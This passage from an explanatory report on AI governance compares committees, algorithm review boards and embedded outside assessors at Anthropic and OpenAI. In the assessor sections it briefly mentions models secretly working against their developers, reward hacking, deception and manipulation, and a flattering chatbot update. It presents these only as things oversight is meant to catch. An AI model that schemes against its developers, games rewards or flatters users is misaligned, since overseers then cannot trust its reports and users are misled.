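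The IAPP found that 49 percent of organizations working on AI governance had a committee for it. It also published how common committees were among organizations reporting various problems. For example, 35 percent of organizations said AI governance lacked representation among senior leaders, and 39 percent of those had a committee. If 49 percent of all respondents had one, then roughly 28 percent of organizations with a committee reported the problem (0.39 × 0.35 / 0.49), compared with 42 percent of those without.

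| Problem | Organizations with a committee (estimate) | Organizations without one (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance lacks representation among senior leaders | 28% | 42% |
| No clear mandate for AI governance | 37% | 51% |
| The board does not understand AI governance | 24% | 40% |
| Shortage of qualified AI professionals | 31% | 31% |
| No tangible metrics for AI governance | 62% | 60% |

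Organizations with committees seem to have better access to senior leaders, but not to specialists or measurements. The IAPP credits effective committees with reducing problems, but its figures are correlations, and a board that already understands AI may be more likely to set up a committee. Organizations that use AI are also much more likely to have one than those that don't. And the survey asked about management problems, not harms that a committee caught before launch.

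### Boards that review each algorithm

Some organizations have a standing board that reviews algorithms before staff use them. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) reports interviews conducted between July and September 2023 with 17 people who worked with AI or data science. Eight worked at organizations with such a board, including all the interviewees from the health sector.

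The boards' procedures differed, but a case could go through steps like these:

1. A developer submits the algorithm with documentation. Some boards review everything, while others wait for developers to ask.
2. The board decides how closely to look, depending on the risk.
3. Members review the documents, often separately. Some large boards delegate the work to groups of three or four.
4. The board approves the algorithm, asks for changes or rejects it, if it has the authority to do so.
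5. Staff monitor the algorithm in use, with quarterly or annual reports at some organizations.

In finance, approval could be almost instant for a low-risk model and take two weeks to a month for a complex one. At one health organization, approval took more than a year for some systems that worked with electronic health records, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each.

| Board | Members | How it decides |
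|---|---|---|
| Government | Privacy officers, researchers, people from industry and nonprofits | It can only advise |
| Technology | At least one person with a technical background and one with a sociotechnical background | It can only advise |
| Health, first example | Experts in ethics, privacy, security, law, operations and clinical care | Unanimous vote |
| Health, second example | A regulatory expert, a biostatistician and an operational leader, with others as needed | The co-chairs decide |
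| Finance (two similar boards) | Model risk officers, with advice from data scientists as needed | Consensus |

A board's voting rule affects how much it benefits from having members of different professions. If approval must be unanimous, a clinician who recognizes dangerous advice can block it even when nobody else sees the problem. On another health board, which decided by majority vote, the other members could outvote the same clinician. But requiring unanimity also lets one reluctant department hold up a product that would help patients.

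The second health board can call in a health equity expert, who would be well placed to ask whether a system works equally well for different groups. But someone must first realize that the question is relevant, as with the specialists Mastercard's core team calls in.

Nearly all the interviewees struggled to define success for a board. One board counted the problems it caught before deployment, and the finance boards looked at overdue findings or the absence of public failures. A rising count of problems is ambiguous, because it can mean that reviewers got better or that developers got worse. Hadley and colleagues judge review boards among the more effective arrangements, but this judgment rests on interviewees' opinions. They recruited some interviewees at a conference on fairness and accountability, where people probably think well of such boards. The interviews describe practice as of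 2023.

### Employees who raise concerns across departments

Without a board, a concern may depend on one employee persuading colleagues in other departments. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) studied technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers had trouble getting attention in companies organized around product launches. Ethics was hard to express in the metrics the companies used to set goals, and frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships the workers relied on. Workers who raised a problem took considerable personal risk, especially those from marginalized backgrounds.

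Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, had earlier interviewed practitioners at companies that built or used AI. They found poorly aligned incentives, a lack of accountability, and organizations that acted only under outside pressure. Hadley and colleagues heard similar complaints. Thirteen of their 17 interviewees mentioned tension between responsible AI and profit. One said that responsible AI staff were often among the first to lose their jobs, because they looked unproductive on measures designed for programmers.

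These studies suggest that departments can also miss a harm because an employee who sees and understands it decides that reporting it to another department is too risky. The company's records would then contain no warning, so outsiders could easily mistake the employee's silence for selective perception.

A formal board may reduce the risk by making criticism part of someone's duties. But five of the eight boards in the 2023 interviews relied on volunteers, and only three made membership part of a job. One interviewee said volunteers were slow to finish reviews because their main work came first.

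### Assessors who work inside the company

Outside assessors don't depend on the company for promotion, but until recently they usually saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model can do damage while the company uses it internally, and some risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo says tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

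Anthropic announced in October that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Syzov (2026) describes the terms in a Ukrainian report. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

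OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of the assessors have published their own descriptions, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the scopes agreed with the other two.

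| Assessor at OpenAI | Specialty | What it will examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Models that secretly work against their developers | Whether training encourages this, whether it happens in tests or internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect it |
| Goodfire | Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings | Training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make safety improvements |
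| METR | Evaluation of advanced models | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its own checks missed |
| Transluce | Analysis of how AI systems behave | How well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) |

Six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to assess the safety of its models. They start from a claim about a model's safety, such as that its training did not encourage subversion. OpenAI gives them training data, test results and versions of the model saved at different stages, and they run their own tests. They can also question OpenAI's researchers, but they can publish what they learn in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but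 not just because a finding is unfavorable. They will publish two reports, in which they can explain how any missing evidence limits their conclusions.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Altman promised in September and that Anthropic had pledged. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff.

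METR's work on Anthropic shows that outside reviewers can add a judgment that differs from the company's. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. A related report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers could see that METR disagreed with the company but could not check much of the reasoning.

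### Harms outside the assessors' scopes

OpenAI says its first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use. None of the four scopes mentions privacy, discrimination, children or emotional dependence. Transluce's work on manipulation comes closest to addressing the harm from the flattering GPT-4o update. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run.

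Anthropic's assessors are somewhat more varied. SecureBio specializes in biological risks. The consulting firm Accenture will work on red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards through its AI business, Faculty. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture will also bring its knowledge of how businesses use AI. That could draw attention to failures in ordinary work, though a firm that advises companies and governments may know less about teenagers who talk to chatbots.

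The narrow focus is partly sensible, because inside access is scarce and may do the most good where outsiders have no alternative. Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect its training data without permission, but anyone with an account and enough test questions can check whether ChatGPT gives worse answers in a regional dialect.

But outsiders can't see how a company responded when its staff raised a problem. An assessor with access to internal messages could have learned what OpenAI's testers said about the flattering update before its launch, or whether Meta's child safety staff objected to the company's chatbot rules. Those records matter as much for social harms as for loss of control, but under the published scopes, no assessor at OpenAI is responsible for looking for them.

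### The White House timetable

In December 2026 the White House set dates for commitments that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had made in a September accord. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
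| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check whether the company is complying |

The five commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing an audit. They also do not specify the auditors' profession. A company could hire accountants, security consultants or AI researchers, who would probably look for different things when asked to audit "model safety".

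The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are the best evidence so far of who the auditors will be. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access, and OpenAI presented its four assessments as part of meeting the same commitments. If these count as audits, the first auditors will mostly be AI safety researchers, along with a large consulting firm. Anthropic wants its evaluators to have expertise in testing advanced models and to know how such tests can go wrong, but it does not list clinical, legal or social-science training as a requirement.

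### Who answers for a shared decision?

Reviewers from six departments can each assume that someone else has checked a problem. A single decision-maker avoids this. Four of Hadley and colleagues' interviewees worked at organizations where one person could approve algorithms, and they valued the speed and clear responsibility. Interviewees also listed drawbacks, including one person's limited knowledge, possible conflicts of interest, and disruption when that person left.

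An organization can combine the two, as three of those four did by also having a review board. It could make each board member responsible for a named risk and one executive responsible for the launch. In the invented county, a specific board member would then be responsible for "unequal service". That person could still do the job badly, but could not assume that it belonged to the privacy office.

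### Advice without the power to stop a release

Three of the eight boards in the interviews had no decision-making power. A more varied board without that power might recognize more harms but still not prevent more of them. OpenAI's managers launched the flattering update despite testers' doubts. The finance boards had narrower membership but could block a model, which may matter more when the main danger is that executives will overrule a warning.

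Advisers without a veto can still put a dated objection on record, which makes it harder for a company to say later that nobody knew. Assessors who can publish their findings have more influence, because customers and lawmakers may react to them. However, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded assessments "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions.

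Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. A bank cannot dismiss its regulator, but *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. METR's right to publish partly answers this objection, since Anthropic would have to end the arrangement publicly.

Funding raises a similar difficulty. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, yet Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay its evaluator, Accenture. Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better, but no such system exists yet. If companies had to wait for one, they would go without these assessors in the meantime.

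### An AI safety team can become another silo

In the IAPP's survey, 15 percent of organizations said their AI governance team was siloed from other teams. A dedicated AI safety team has its own training, vocabulary and idea of what counts as a serious incident, just as a privacy office does. If its members mostly study loss of control, they may treat discrimination or emotional dependence as another team's subject.

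Outside assessors can share that outlook. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. As at NASA, a shared background could lead assessors and the companies they assess to accept the same risks.

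METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is evidence that these ties have not made it approve the company's work automatically. But the disagreement was about automated AI research, a risk both organizations already considered important, so it provides little evidence about whether either would notice a harm that neither was studying.

The case for specialists is still strong, because a committee of generalists would struggle to tell whether a model was hiding its aims. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). One team can also combine expertise in several risks. Cohere, which builds AI models for businesses, has a dedicated team of safety and security specialists and legal, policy, product and compliance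 staff. It works on risks including cybersecurity, misinformation, bias and performance across languages.

Cohere also tells customers to do their own assessments after they adapt a model, because adapting it can introduce bias. The invented county would therefore have to do some of the checking of its chatbot itself, whatever mix of professions the developer employed.
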